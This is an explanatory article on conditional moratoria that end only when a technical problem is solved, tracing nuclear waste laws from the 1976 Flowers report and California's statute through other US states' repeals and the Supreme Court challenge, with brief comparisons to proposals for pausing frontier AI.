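# Moratoria that end only when a technical problem is solved: nuclear waste laws and proposals to pause frontier AI

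## What is a conditional moratorium, and why was nuclear waste its first great test?

A conditional moratorium halts an activity, by law or agreement, until a stated condition is met, with no fixed end date. From 1976, several governments refused to allow new nuclear reactors until someone could show a safe way to dispose of the radioactive waste. California passed such a law that year, and Sweden followed in 1977. More recent proposals would halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) until someone can show that people can control it.

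Conditional moratoria predate the nuclear waste laws. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until the hazards were clearer, and a conference the following year replaced that halt with safety rules. The nuclear moratoria were laws, though, and they kept an established industry from expanding. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, says in its guide *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* that eight states still enforce moratoria of some kind. Some of the conditions for lifting them have gone unmet for half a century.

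### The working parts

Several parts determine how a conditional moratorium works. It must define the activity it halts, which may be as narrow as construction permits for new reactors or as broad as any use of nuclear power. It may also include exemptions. Connecticut, for instance, has allowed new construction at its one operating nuclear site since 2022. The release condition is the finding or event that ends the halt, and the certifier is the person or body with authority to declare that the condition has been met. Maine assigns part of that job to its Public Utilities Commission, and Massachusetts assigns part of it to both houses of its legislature. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the certifier may make the declaration.

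The remaining part is the default, which is what happens if nobody acts. Under a conditional moratorium, the ban stays if nobody develops the technology or the certifier never rules. Opponents of the activity therefore have a reason to contest every favourable finding, and its supporters have a reason to get the technical work done or, if that looks hopeless, to campaign for repeal.

Unlike a conditional moratorium, a fixed-term pause ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. The ten-year stop on new nuclear plants that Swiss voters approved in 1990 expired this way. A permanent ban has no release condition. Austria has prohibited nuclear power stations by law since 1978, and its environment ministry, the Lebensministerium (2007), described a consensus across all parties that the technology is too risky and burdens future generations. Parliament could repeal that law, but no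 discovery about waste would end it automatically.

Ordinary licensing requires an applicant to show that its own installation meets the rules. In 2026, for example, Finland's nuclear safety authority, STUK, found that the waste company Posiva had met the safety requirements for an operating permit, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. Under a conditional moratorium, even a utility with a faultless reactor design gets no permit, because the unsolved technical problem is outside its application and often outside its control.

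### Spent fuel, reprocessing and the repository

When a reactor splits uranium atoms, the fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive. Other uranium atoms absorb neutrons without splitting and turn into heavier elements such as plutonium. Spent fuel, the uranium fuel removed from a reactor, contains all of these. A committee of Ontario's legislature put the dose one metre from a newly discharged fuel bundle at about 200,000 rem an hour. Someone standing there would exceed a nuclear worker's annual limit at the time, 5 rem, in about a tenth of a second. The committee's report appears in CCNR's *Findings HLW*, a Canadian anti-nuclear group's online collection of extracts from official documents.

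How long the danger lasts depends on the kind of exposure. Fission products account for most of the early heat and penetrating radiation, and the Ontario committee estimated that they decay to relatively low levels in about 600 years. *Finland to open the world’s first final repository for spent nuclear fuel*, a page from the Swedish utility Vattenfall, gives roughly 1,000 years for direct radiation. After that, the main risk is swallowing the material, for example in contaminated groundwater, and the heavy elements emit radiation for several hundred thousand years. The Ontario committee also said that after about 17,000 years spent fuel is roughly as toxic as the ore it came from. That is compatible with the longer figure, since uranium ore is itself toxic, but it sounds much less alarming.

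High-level waste, the most radioactive category, is either spent fuel that its owner treats as waste or the residue of reprocessing, the chemical separation of reusable uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. Planners expected a great deal of reprocessing. It would empty the cooling ponds at power stations and supply plutonium for fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. The industry also expected reprocessing to delay the need for a permanent disposal site by about a decade. By 1976 this plan was failing in the United States. Hansard's *Nuclear Power and the Environment* records Lord Sherfield, a former head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, telling the House of Lords that President Ford had just stopped treating reprocessing as necessary and inevitable. Ford was concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons. Even a thriving reprocessing industry would still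 have had to dispose of the fission products.

Most specialists came to favour a geological repository, a disposal site hundreds of metres underground that isolates waste without human upkeep. At Onkalo in Finland, Posiva plans to put spent fuel in copper canisters and surround them with bentonite clay, which swells when wet. Radioactive material could reach drinking water only if water got through the clay, corroded the canister, dissolved the fuel and carried the material up through the rock. The design life is 100,000 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In August 2026, Posiva drilled the first hole for a real canister, 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres across (Nuclear News, *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository*, 2026).

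### Why the reactors came first

Civil nuclear power grew out of weapons programmes that were already accumulating waste. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly on atomic energy and allowed no private commercial use, according to a history from the NRC, the federal body that now licenses reactors. A new Act in 1954 let utilities own and operate plants. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Energy* (1979) counted 41 utilities running some 70 large plants by that year.

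The historical analysis *Federal Policy for the Disposal of Highly Radioactive Wastes* traces officials' debates about nuclear waste back to 1949, and finds that two successive federal agencies tried for three decades to produce a satisfactory plan and failed. Several circumstances made it easy to continue with nuclear power without one. The volume of high-level waste was small, and storage ponds worked. The Ontario committee, which severely criticised the Canadian research programme, still found interim storage satisfactory and saw no safety problem in further delay. Reprocessing plants were supposed to take the fuel away before long. Sherfield was probably right that most scientists and engineers regarded disposal as a technical problem they could solve.

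The geological evidence did not yet support that confidence. A panel of earth scientists reporting to the US Environmental Protection Agency said it was "surprised and dismayed" at how little data existed on granite, basalt and shale, thirty years after weapons waste had begun to accumulate. Researchers were only then learning how water behaves in salt beds. Resources' *The Faustian Bargain*, an essay on the use of cost-benefit analysis for nuclear fission, raised another objection, which better data would not have answered. It argued that technical experts should not settle the matter alone, because the benefits are easy to quantify and the hazards to distant generations are not.

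### The Flowers report

Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing panel that advised the government, turned this unease into a proposed rule. Its sixth report, published in September 1976, became known as the Flowers Report after the commission's chairman, the physicist Sir Brian Flowers. Hansard (1976) records an MP reading out the central recommendation that December: there should be "no commitment to a large programme of nuclear fission power" until someone had "demonstrated beyond reasonable doubt that a method exists" for safely containing long-lived, highly radioactive waste "for the indefinite future".

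The commissioners thought it would be neither wise nor justified to abandon fission, and they were confident that researchers would find an acceptable solution for the waste. But in the paragraphs that CCNR reproduces, they called it "irresponsible and morally wrong" to commit future generations to fission on a massive scale without first showing that at least one method of isolating the waste works. They saw two reasonable options, burial in rock on land and burial beneath the ocean bed, and thought both needed more study.

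The Commission's condition applied only to a "large" programme, and it had in mind an expansion several decades away, particularly one built on fast reactors. In May 1977 the Environment Secretary, Peter Shore, accepted that waste problems had to be "dealt with" before any large additional programme, but he told the Commons that the coming decisions on ordinary reactors involved no commitment to such a programme (Hansard, 1977). He took waste policy away from the energy department and announced an advisory committee that would report to Parliament every year. However, he gave nobody the power to declare the problem solved, and no legal halt backed the principle he had accepted.

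Canadians tried to fill some of these gaps. Robert Uffen, a former vice-chairman of the utility Ontario Hydro, borrowed the British wording and defined "large" as 20,000 megawatts. In 1980 Ontario's Royal Commission on Electric Power Planning reversed the default, so that building would continue unless waste research fell behind.

| Part | Flowers report, 1976 | British government, 1977 | Ontario royal commission, 1980 |
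|---|---|---|---|
| Activity halted | Commitment to a large fission programme | Any large additional programme | Additional nuclear stations |
| Exemptions | Smaller programmes, by implication | Near-term decisions on ordinary reactors | Existing stations, by implication |
| Condition | A method of safe containment exists | Waste problems "dealt with" | Satisfactory technical and social progress by 1990 |
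| Certifier | None named | None named | Advisory committees, regulators and the people of Ontario |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | None stated | "Satisfactory" |
| If nobody acts | No large programme | No large programme | Building continues |

The Ontario commissioners named several judges but did not say what should happen if the judges disagreed, or what would end a moratorium once someone had declared it.

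In *Setting out a UK disposal strategy* (Nuclear Engineering International, 1999), Flowers endorsed a House of Lords finding that the waste already existed and that expanding or shrinking nuclear power would make little difference to the size of the problem. This weakens the case for a moratorium as protection against waste, at least in Britain. It does less to weaken the case for using a moratorium as leverage to get disposal settled. Flowers expected climate change to revive demand for reactors, which would put the country under great pressure to settle disposal first. The UK government now calls nuclear energy essential to its clean energy plans, but Britain still has no repository for high-level waste.

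### What "demonstrated" can mean

Nobody can test a nuclear waste repository for 100,000 years before deciding whether to permit reactors, the way engineers can load a bridge before opening it to traffic. Researchers instead study the pieces separately. They corrode copper in laboratories, heat rock underground, measure how water moves through fractures and examine natural ore deposits that have stayed in place for a very long time. Then they combine the results in a computer model and project it forward. Some processes are too slow to show up in any experiment, and some events, such as an ice age, will not occur during the test. The model may also leave something out, and running it more often will not reveal the omission.

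American regulators dealt with this by writing down a weaker standard. A rule of the Environmental Protection Agency, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (2006) sets out, covers the total release of radioactive material over 10,000 years. If *R* is that release and *L* the permitted quantity, the designers must provide a reasonable expectation that

P(*R* > *L*) < 1/10 and P(*R* > 10*L*) < 1/1,000.

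These probabilities come from models, not from failure rates observed in real repositories. The rule itself states that proof of future performance "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". The agency issued the rule in 1985 (Code of Federal Regulations, 1985), nine years after the Flowers commissioners asked for demonstration beyond reasonable doubt. And 10,000 years is only a fraction of the several hundred thousand years that the heavy elements remain radioactive.

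The British phrase comes from criminal trials, where juries apply it to past events. It gives little guidance to someone who must certify what will happen in the distant future. Sherfield told the Lords that proof of 100 per cent was impossible, "so it becomes a question of judgment". A Canadian government paper of 1982 noted that neither Canada nor the wider world had agreed on what acceptable performance was. The Ontario committee had made a similar complaint, that there were no criteria for judging a proposed solution and no procedure for deciding when a phase of the research was complete. Without these, good science alone could not have settled the matter.

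Even people who accept modelling as evidence can disagree about what counts as a solution. Some would say "a method exists" once an engineering design has laboratory support, while others would require measurements of the rock at a particular site, a regulator's approval, or a facility that is already taking waste. California's law, as *Preemption* summarizes it, bars new reactors until disposal technology is "demonstrated and approved", while Maine requires a permanent facility to be in full operation by the time a new plant is finished. One standard can be met decades before another. In 1999 Flowers thought the technical assurance was good enough to begin choosing sites, but he expected the first burial of waste to be at least 25 years away and more likely 50. Even an open repository would not settle the question completely. STUK's project manager said that operation at Onkalo would bring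 the "first experience" of how the plans work in practice, and STUK wants Posiva to keep updating its safety case, the structured argument that the site will stay safe over the long term.

Anyone drafting a similar moratorium for AI has to specify the same six parts and, as with nuclear waste, will be asking for assurance about behaviour that nobody can observe in advance. The nuclear laws have been in force long enough to provide evidence on whether certifiers applied the condition as written or relaxed it once finished reactors were waiting for fuel, and whether moratoria ended because someone met the condition or because legislators gave up on it. They also provide evidence on how much room courts left for a state to impose a moratorium against the wishes of a national regulator, whether conditions in stages worked better than a single test, and whether the halt drew money and people into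 waste research or shrank the industry that was supposed to pay for a solution.

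## What did American states require, and how did their moratoria end?

In the fifty years since California passed its law, six states have repealed their nuclear moratoria, and others have added exceptions to theirs. None of the six waited for a certifier to find that the waste problem had been solved. California, whose law is the best documented, has never made that finding either, and its moratorium still stands.

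### Proposition 15 and the laws of 1976

California adopted its condition during a fight over a harsher measure. The Warren-Alquist Act of 1974 had already created a five-member Energy Commission to regulate power plants. According to the United States Court of Appeals (9th Circuit) in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Com'n* (1982), a utility first sent the Commission a notice of intention proposing at least three sites, then applied for certification, the final approval, with a detailed design. Coal, gas and nuclear plants all went through the same steps.

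In 1976 opponents of nuclear power got Proposition 15 onto the California ballot. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025), it would have banned new nuclear plants completely and put extra restrictions on those already running. Voters rejected it, but in the same year legislators added three sections to the Warren-Alquist Act that stopped new nuclear plants until the state could make certain findings.

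The legislation may have become law around the time of the vote on Proposition 15, though the Washington Examiner places it afterward. *AB 2647* (2026), a bill analysis by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, lists the two main measures as chapters 194 and 196 of the 1976 statutes. California numbers its statutes as they become law, and a bill that the governor signed on September 30, 2026 is chapter 830. Numbers as low as 194 therefore suggest the middle of the year, around the time of the ballot. If so, some who voted against Proposition 15 may have known that a milder halt was coming or already in place.

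### What the California law says

Section 25524.2 of the California Public Resources Code contains the waste condition. It exempts four reactors by name, Diablo Canyon 1 and 2 and San Onofre 2 and 3, which were already going through permitting. It bars every other nuclear fission plant, "including any to which this chapter does not otherwise apply". The Energy Commission's ordinary authority covers thermal plants of 50 megawatts or more, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026), so without that clause a developer might have escaped the moratorium by building a smaller reactor.

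The ban lasts until the Commission finds that someone has developed a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level waste, that it exists, and that the United States has approved it "through its authorized agency". The Commission cannot make this finding without federal approval, however strong the scientific evidence is, and a foreign regulator's approval of a foreign repository is no substitute. Even with federal approval, the Commission must find for itself that the technology exists and counts as demonstrated.

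The law defines disposal as "permanent and terminal disposition", which excludes indefinite storage, though it allows a method that would let people retrieve the waste later. It expressly does not require a disposal facility to be available when the Commission makes its finding. It does not define "demonstrated", so commissioners could still disagree about how much testing is enough. The text does not forbid them from insisting on a prototype that had taken real waste, though this would fit poorly with the provision on facilities.

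The Commission then sends a favourable finding to the Legislature with its reasons. It may begin certifying plants after 100 legislative days unless either house votes, by simple majority, to disaffirm the finding. A house that does so must explain why and, as far as possible, tell the Commission how to correct the problem. The Commission then reconsiders. If it reaches the same conclusion, both houses would have to pass a statute within another 100 legislative days to void the finding, so one house alone can delay the end of the moratorium but not prevent it. Nobody has tested this procedure, because the Commission has never sent the Legislature a favourable finding.

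While the ban lasts, the Commission must keep accepting and processing applications, and other agencies may issue their own permits, but the utility may not install permanent equipment or structures. A utility can therefore spend years preparing at its own risk, hoping that the federal government will approve the required technology before the utility runs out of money.

Section 25524.1 of the California Public Resources Code bars nuclear plants that require fuel reprocessing until the Commission finds that a federal agency has approved a technology for building and running reprocessing plants. It gives the Legislature the same powers of review. The Commission must also find, for each plant, that there will be room to store or reprocess the spent fuel when the reactor needs it. Enough of that storage must be off site to keep space at the plant for a full reactor core, in case the operator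 has to empty the reactor. The remaining 1976 section required a study of whether to put reactors underground or behind earth banks. The Commission concluded in 1978 that rules requiring this were unwarranted.

### The finding of January 1978

The Legislature wanted to know by January 1978 whether the Commission could make the findings on reprocessing and disposal. The Commission answered on 25 January. Environmental Law Reporter's *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1979), which reprints a federal trial court's judgment, gives the Commission's reasons. The Commission concluded that the ban on plants that require reprocessing did not apply to anyone, because the federal government did not require reprocessing and reactors could run without it. It would judge storage space when it reviewed a particular plant. But it could not make the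 finding on disposal, because federal agencies had not approved a disposal technology.

As the Commission reads California's law, disposal is the only technical condition that matters as long as reactors can run without reprocessing. Later summaries often say that the law requires approved technologies for both reprocessing and disposal. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which analyses ballot proposals for the state, described it that way in 2013.

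Governor Jerry Brown, who opposed new nuclear plants, had appointed all five commissioners, and they might have refused anyway. But the reason they gave was easy to check, and commissioners who strongly supported nuclear power would have had to report the same thing. Tying a finding to another agency's formal act has the advantage of making it depend less on the certifier's own views, though it also leaves the certifier able to do very little to bring that act about.

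Three utilities asked the Commission to reconsider, and in March it refused. Ryan (1978), in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, reported the refusal to the NRC and attached the order. The Commission described its finding as advice to the Legislature, "not a final order". The finding was meant to help legislators decide whether to exempt a plant that a utility had already proposed. The Commission promised to keep monitoring federal work, to investigate on its own initiative and to consider petitions with significant new evidence.

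The order also listed federal steps that could lead the Commission to change its mind:

- general environmental standards for waste disposal, which it expected from the Environmental Protection Agency in 1978–79;
- NRC criteria for the performance of waste and the design of repositories, also in 1978–79;
- environmental impact statements, by the early 1980s;
- the licensing and operation of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground research facility, by the mid-1980s.

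This was the closest thing California had to a set of milestones. Federal officials and utilities could see from it what kind of evidence the Commission would look at, but not how many of the steps would be enough. The timetable also proved optimistic. The environmental standards, for example, did not come out until 1985. The law professor Laurence Tribe, a strong supporter of the California laws, had thought the wait for a disposal technology could easily extend into the 1990s.

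Calling the finding advisory made no practical difference, because when a law keeps a ban in place until someone approves lifting it, a provisional refusal leaves the ban in force just as a final one would. The trial judge pointed out that the state could not license any nuclear plants for the time being, whatever the Commission called its decision.

### Sundesert

The first project to face the finding requirement was Sundesert, a pair of 974-megawatt reactors that San Diego Gas & Electric planned to build near Blythe, in the southern California desert. The project had already cost about $100 million when its backers asked the Legislature for an exemption in April 1978. Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans* reported that a key committee rejected the exemption bill nine to four. The project ended the following month.

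The parties to the lawsuit that *Environmental Law Reporter* documents disputed how much the moratorium contributed to Sundesert's suspension. One of the plaintiffs, Robert Thornberry, had worked on licensing Sundesert and lost his job when the company stopped. The state's lawyers argued that the project would have died anyway, because the company could not get a general rate increase to pay for work in progress. Thornberry's side agreed that money had contributed. But the company's board had passed a resolution citing the failure to win an exemption as one reason for suspending the project, and the judge found a "substantial likelihood" that Sundesert would have gone ahead without the nuclear laws.

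That conclusion deserves some caution, because the judge needed it only to decide whether Thornberry had the right to sue, and he ruled without a trial at which witnesses could have argued over the company's finances. The law would certainly have kept Sundesert from getting a certificate in 1978, but it is much less clear whether the company could have afforded to finish the plant with one. Public opposition was also strong enough to stop projects even without the waste condition. In March 1978, Kern County voters rejected a proposal for four reactors by 70 per cent to 30. The judge went on to strike down the waste section, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983.

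### Later reviews

The Commission considered the question again in 2005 and reached the same conclusion. Mariotte, who directed an anti-nuclear campaign group, quoted approvingly from a draft in which the Commission's consultants concluded that it could not approve a new nuclear plant at that time and that no company was likely to apply for one in the near future. By then companies had, for their own reasons, mostly stopped seeking approval for new plants.

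In 2013 campaigners proposed an initiative that would have extended the condition to plants already in operation. Diablo Canyon would have had to shut immediately and stay shut until the Commission and the Legislature agreed that federal authorities had approved reprocessing and disposal technologies. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought those conditions were unlikely to be met "for at least many years". It also warned that a court might treat the shutdown as a taking of private property and that compensation could exceed $2 billion. The proposal never took effect. The 1976 legislation had avoided this problem by exempting reactors on which utilities had already spent heavily.

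The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 2647* (2026) notes that the Commission has no recent independent evaluation. The committee relied instead on federal reports confirming that the country has no permanent repository or reprocessing facility for commercial spent fuel. The country's underground facility for defence waste does not accept fuel from power stations.

The statute requires an approved and demonstrated method but does not require a facility to be ready, although people now commonly describe the condition as though it required a repository. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026), for instance, says that new plants must wait until the federal government has found a place for permanent storage. The lack of federal approval shows that the condition is unmet, but the lack of a repository alone does not. If a federal agency did approve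 a method, the Commission could no longer rely on the missing approval and would have to decide what "demonstrated" means.

### What other states require

The Nuclear Energy Institute traces the state moratoria to concerns about waste and other problems, including the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the cost overruns of the period. The states' conditions therefore vary. The table shows what a developer would need in each state in 2026, beyond the usual permits.

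| State | What new construction needs | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A federally approved, demonstrated disposal technology | Energy Commission, with review by the Legislature | In force |
| Massachusetts | A statewide vote, a federally approved disposal pathway, and emergency and decommissioning plans | Voters, then both houses | In force |
| Minnesota | A permanent, federally approved disposal facility | None named | In force |
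| Oregon | A federal repository and a statewide vote | Voters, for the vote | In force |
| Maine | A statewide vote, a disposal method that meets federal standards, and a permanent facility in full operation when the plant is complete | Voters and the Public Utilities Commission | In force |
| Hawaii | A two-thirds vote in both houses | Legislature | In force |
| Rhode Island, Vermont | Legislative approval | Legislature | In force |
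| Connecticut | Nothing extra at the Millstone site; a local vote for advanced reactors elsewhere | Local voters | Partly lifted, 2022 and 2025 |
| New York | No statewide condition; limits remain on Long Island | None named | Mostly lifted decades ago |
| Wisconsin | No moratorium | – | Repealed 2016 |
| Kentucky | No moratorium | – | Repealed 2017 |
| Montana | No moratorium | – | Repealed 2021 |
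| West Virginia | No moratorium | – | Repealed 2022 |
| Illinois | No moratorium | – | Repealed 2026 |
| New Jersey | No moratorium | – | Repealed 2026 |

The industry's count of eight remaining moratoria includes three states, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont, where the only requirement is the legislature's consent. A discovery about waste is neither necessary nor sufficient to end those restrictions. The Institute describes the moratoria in the other five states as related to waste disposal.

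The same federal decision would have different effects in the five states. Suppose a federal agency approved a repository in 2030 and builders needed twenty years to finish it. California's Energy Commission could make its finding immediately if it considered the method demonstrated. In Massachusetts, the two houses would have to decide whether a repository under construction meant that a disposal pathway was in place. Minnesota and Oregon require an actual facility or repository, so a developer there would probably wait longer. In Maine, a reactor ready in 2045 would be five years too early, because the repository would not be finished until 2050.

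A requirement for an operating facility is easy to check, because people can see whether the facility is open. It also gives the strongest protection against lifting a moratorium for a promising design that never gets built. But it makes a state's energy policy depend on the construction schedule, budget and local politics of a project elsewhere. A condition about technology depends less on these things, and researchers can do more to satisfy it, but it leaves much more room to argue about whether they have succeeded.

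Voters in Maine, Massachusetts and Oregon could refuse a plant for any reason, even if every expert agreed that the waste problem was solved. That is a reasonable power for them to have over a large industrial project, but it means that solving the technical problem only allows developers in those states to ask voters for approval.

### Repeal and exemption

State legislatures that ended their moratoria outright did so by changing the law. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists six full repeals, from Wisconsin in 2016 to New Jersey and Illinois in 2026, and the United States had no licensed repository for commercial spent fuel in any of those years. Federal law required the government to start taking the fuel by 1998, and Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but funding for the site ended in 2011. A governor or legislature that wanted reactors could therefore wait indefinitely or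 drop the condition.

Some states passed narrower exemptions. Connecticut first exempted its existing site, Millstone, and in 2025 allowed other communities to host advanced reactors if local voters agreed, with state money for early planning. Illinois first allowed small reactors and later repealed the rest of its restriction. Such exemptions let legislators support a particular site or technology without saying that the original condition was a mistake, and they make further exemptions easier to request.

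In California, supporters of nuclear power have tried both. The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources lists seven bills between 2007 and 2026 that failed before it:

- a plain repeal, in 2007;
- a repeal with new conditions on earthquakes, cooling water and waste storage, in 2008;
- two bills, in 2008 and 2009, to exempt the first plant that obtained an early site permit from the NRC;
- two bills, in 2023 and 2025, to exempt small modular reactors, meaning reactors of up to 300 megawatts;
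- a bill to exempt microreactors, in 2026.

The 2025 bill died without a hearing. Since 2007, the moratorium has survived more because of this one committee than because of any new technical judgement by the Energy Commission. The committee could have let a repeal or an exemption go forward each time, while the Commission needed a federal approval to rely on before it could end the moratorium.

### The arguments over repeal

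Much of the debate is about dry storage, in which operators can move spent fuel that has cooled in a pond into sealed steel containers on the plant site. The Nuclear Energy Institute calls this interim storage safe and secure, and the NRC regulates it. According to the Washington Examiner, the 2008 repeal bill would have required state agencies to consider such containers appropriate for permanent storage. Opponents reply that the fuel stays hazardous for far longer than anyone can promise to look after a container.

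The two sides are partly answering different questions. Decades of storage are good evidence that the country can wait for a repository, but not evidence of the "permanent and terminal disposition" that California's law requires. A legislator who finds dry storage good enough has a reason to repeal the condition, but not to declare it met. The 2008 bill blurred this distinction because it would have treated storage as disposal.

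The groups that opposed AB 2647 told the Senate committee that, without a disposal system, nobody can work out the full cost of running a reactor. California's experience gives them some support. The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources reported that the state's electricity customers have paid billions of dollars towards a repository that does not exist. The state's closed plants still keep their high-level waste on site. The committee forecast that decommissioning San Onofre would cost more than $4.5 billion.

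Small reactors have become the favourite candidates for an exemption. According to the Senate committee's analysis, they need less initial investment than conventional reactors and can be built on more sites, but are largely at the demonstration stage. The Breakthrough Institute's *Modernizing California's Nuclear Policy* argues that the state should let advanced reactors compete with other clean sources on cost, performance and the needs of the system. This is a sensible case for new reactors in general, but it has little to do with waste, the reason for the moratorium. The small designs described in the Senate analysis as among the most mature use low-enriched uranium and ordinary water and would also leave spent fuel behind, so exempting them would waive the waste condition without any progress on waste.

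The pressure for repeal comes mainly from demand for electricity, which the Nuclear Energy Institute attributes to artificial intelligence, manufacturing and electrification. California also has a legal target of 100 per cent zero-carbon electricity by 2045, and supporters of nuclear power argue that wind and solar need to be paired with a source that can run at any hour. A 2022 Breakthrough Institute study, cited by the Washington Examiner, estimated that the state would miss out on up to $12 billion in capital investment between 2020 and 2040 if it kept its laws limiting nuclear power. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, and its estimate assumes that developers would have come if the laws had been lifted.

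Penn reports that solar, wind, hydropower and geothermal plants produced 70 per cent of the electricity generated in California in 2025, up from about 49 per cent in 2020. This supports the campaigner Bob Keefe's claim that renewables and batteries are the cheapest and fastest option. But Penn also reports that the state imports about a quarter of its electricity, some of it from gas, coal and nuclear plants elsewhere, and that its households paid $347 for 1,000 kilowatt-hours in June 2026, compared with $183 nationally. Supporters of reactors see high prices as a reason to add reliable supply, while critics say that new reactors, which usually cost more than planned, would raise prices further.

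Cost is disputed even at Diablo Canyon, the one plant still running. Its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, says that the plant keeps the state's electricity costs down. The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources says that it loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which the company's customers cover.

The Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group that wants to keep the moratorium, also objects to the timing. It says in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* that hundreds of staff have left the NRC while the agency rewrites its rules to speed up approvals. If that has weakened the regulator, it affects the release condition as well as reactor safety, because California's law relies on federal approval of a disposal method. The Energy Commission's separate finding would then be a more important check than it seemed in 1978, when there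 was no federal approval to examine.

### California's study of 2026

AB 2647 began as another exemption. Lisa Calderon, a Democratic Assembly member, introduced it with a Republican colleague in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) explained that the bill would have let California approve next-generation reactor technologies that the federal government had licensed since 2005. In April, shortly before the hearing in the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources, an amendment replaced the exemption with a study. The Committee to Bridge the Gap announced that the bill had been defeated.

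The committee approved the bill without the exemption by 11 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026). Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September. The Energy Commission must now assess whether new nuclear plants could meet the state's electricity needs at a reasonable cost. Opponents had warned that a rushed study would be biased and incomplete, and legislators moved the deadline from July 2027 to January 2028.

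The law also lets state agencies consider nuclear power in their long-term planning. Calderon said the agencies had left it out of their 2021 models of a zero-carbon grid because of the moratorium. If so, the moratorium, which was meant to stop construction until the state knew more about waste, had also discouraged the state from studying what it was giving up by not building reactors.

Calderon said in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026) that the study would provide "the information to make a new choice". The April version of the bill directed the Commission to cover waste disposal, costs, reliability and jobs, and to recommend changes to the moratorium, a much broader question than the one it was given in 1976. Until legislators act on the study, the old condition applies, and a company cannot build even a federally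 licensed reactor design in California.

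## How did the US Supreme Court treat California's moratorium?

California's waste condition survives partly because of *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983), in which all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to let it stand. Seven of them did so by treating the law as an economic measure, and said that a state could not block new reactors on safety grounds.

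### How Congress divided the work

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law. Congress can pre-empt state law explicitly. If it has not, courts ask whether it has taken over a whole field, in which case states may not regulate that field even if their rules agree with federal ones. Courts also ask whether the state law conflicts with federal law, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

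The Atomic Energy Act does not expressly forbid states from refusing reactors, so the challenge to California's law depended on these implied forms of pre-emption. The 1954 Act gave a federal commission exclusive power to license nuclear materials. Section 271 left unchanged other authorities' power over the "generation, sale, or transmission" of nuclear electricity. In 1959 Congress added section 274, which kept the construction and operation of reactors under federal control but preserved state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The utilities relied on section 274's grant of federal control, while California relied on the state power it preserved.

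Minnesota had earlier set limits on radioactive discharges that were stricter than the federal ones. A federal appeals court struck them down in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment the next year without a full opinion. California's lawyers therefore had good reason to avoid defending their law as radiation protection. The alternative was to defend it as an exercise of the states' long-standing power over the economics of electric utilities. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, traces this approach to an article by Laurence Tribe, who argued the state's case.

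### Two defeats and a reversal

California's economic argument failed at first. In the 1979 judgment that Environmental Law Reporter reprints, Judge Enright refused to treat the state's economic purpose as conclusive. On California's reasoning, he wrote, Minnesota could have saved its discharge limits by describing them as a way to reduce the future cost of treating cancer. He looked instead at the law's effect, which was to contradict the NRC's decision that companies could build reactors before anyone had demonstrated a disposal technology. Enright also thought that the federal policy of encouraging nuclear power would fail if all fifty states passed laws like California's.

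Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison won a broader ruling the following year. In *Pac. Gas & Elec. Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Dev* (E.D. Cal. 1980), Judge Real struck down the waste condition and many of the state's ordinary certification requirements for nuclear plants. He said he had neither the power nor the inclination to enter the wider controversy over nuclear energy.

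In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1982), the Ninth Circuit reversed both judgments. It also cast doubt on Enright's finding that the moratorium had stopped the Sundesert project. The day before the company gave up, the state's utility regulator had told it that most further spending would be at its shareholders' risk. The exemption bill had passed the state Senate and, by the court's account, was still pending in the Assembly. A judge or jury could have concluded that money was the real obstacle, so Enright should not have decided the question without a trial. Robert Thornberry, the engineer who had lost his job, had not alleged that the company would rehire him if the project resumed.

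The utilities had a firmer basis for suing. After a trial on whether the law had injured them, Real found that they had cancelled plans for new reactors because of California's requirements and would revive those plans if the courts removed the requirements. The appeals judges accepted these findings, though they acknowledged that financing or federal licensing might still stop the plants.

On pre-emption, the Ninth Circuit compared the moratorium with Proposition 15, which set harsher conditions. The proposition would have required Congress to remove its cap on liability for nuclear accidents, and California's legislators to find for themselves that reactor safety systems were adequate and that waste could be stored without danger to the public. Under the moratorium, which legislators wrote as an alternative, the federal government would judge whether a disposal method was safe, and California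 would determine only whether an approved method existed. According to Tarlock, the Legislature enacted the moratorium just before the June vote, and it would not have taken effect if the proposition had passed.

### What the Supreme Court decided

About thirty states filed briefs supporting California when the case reached the Supreme Court. The federal government sided with the utilities.

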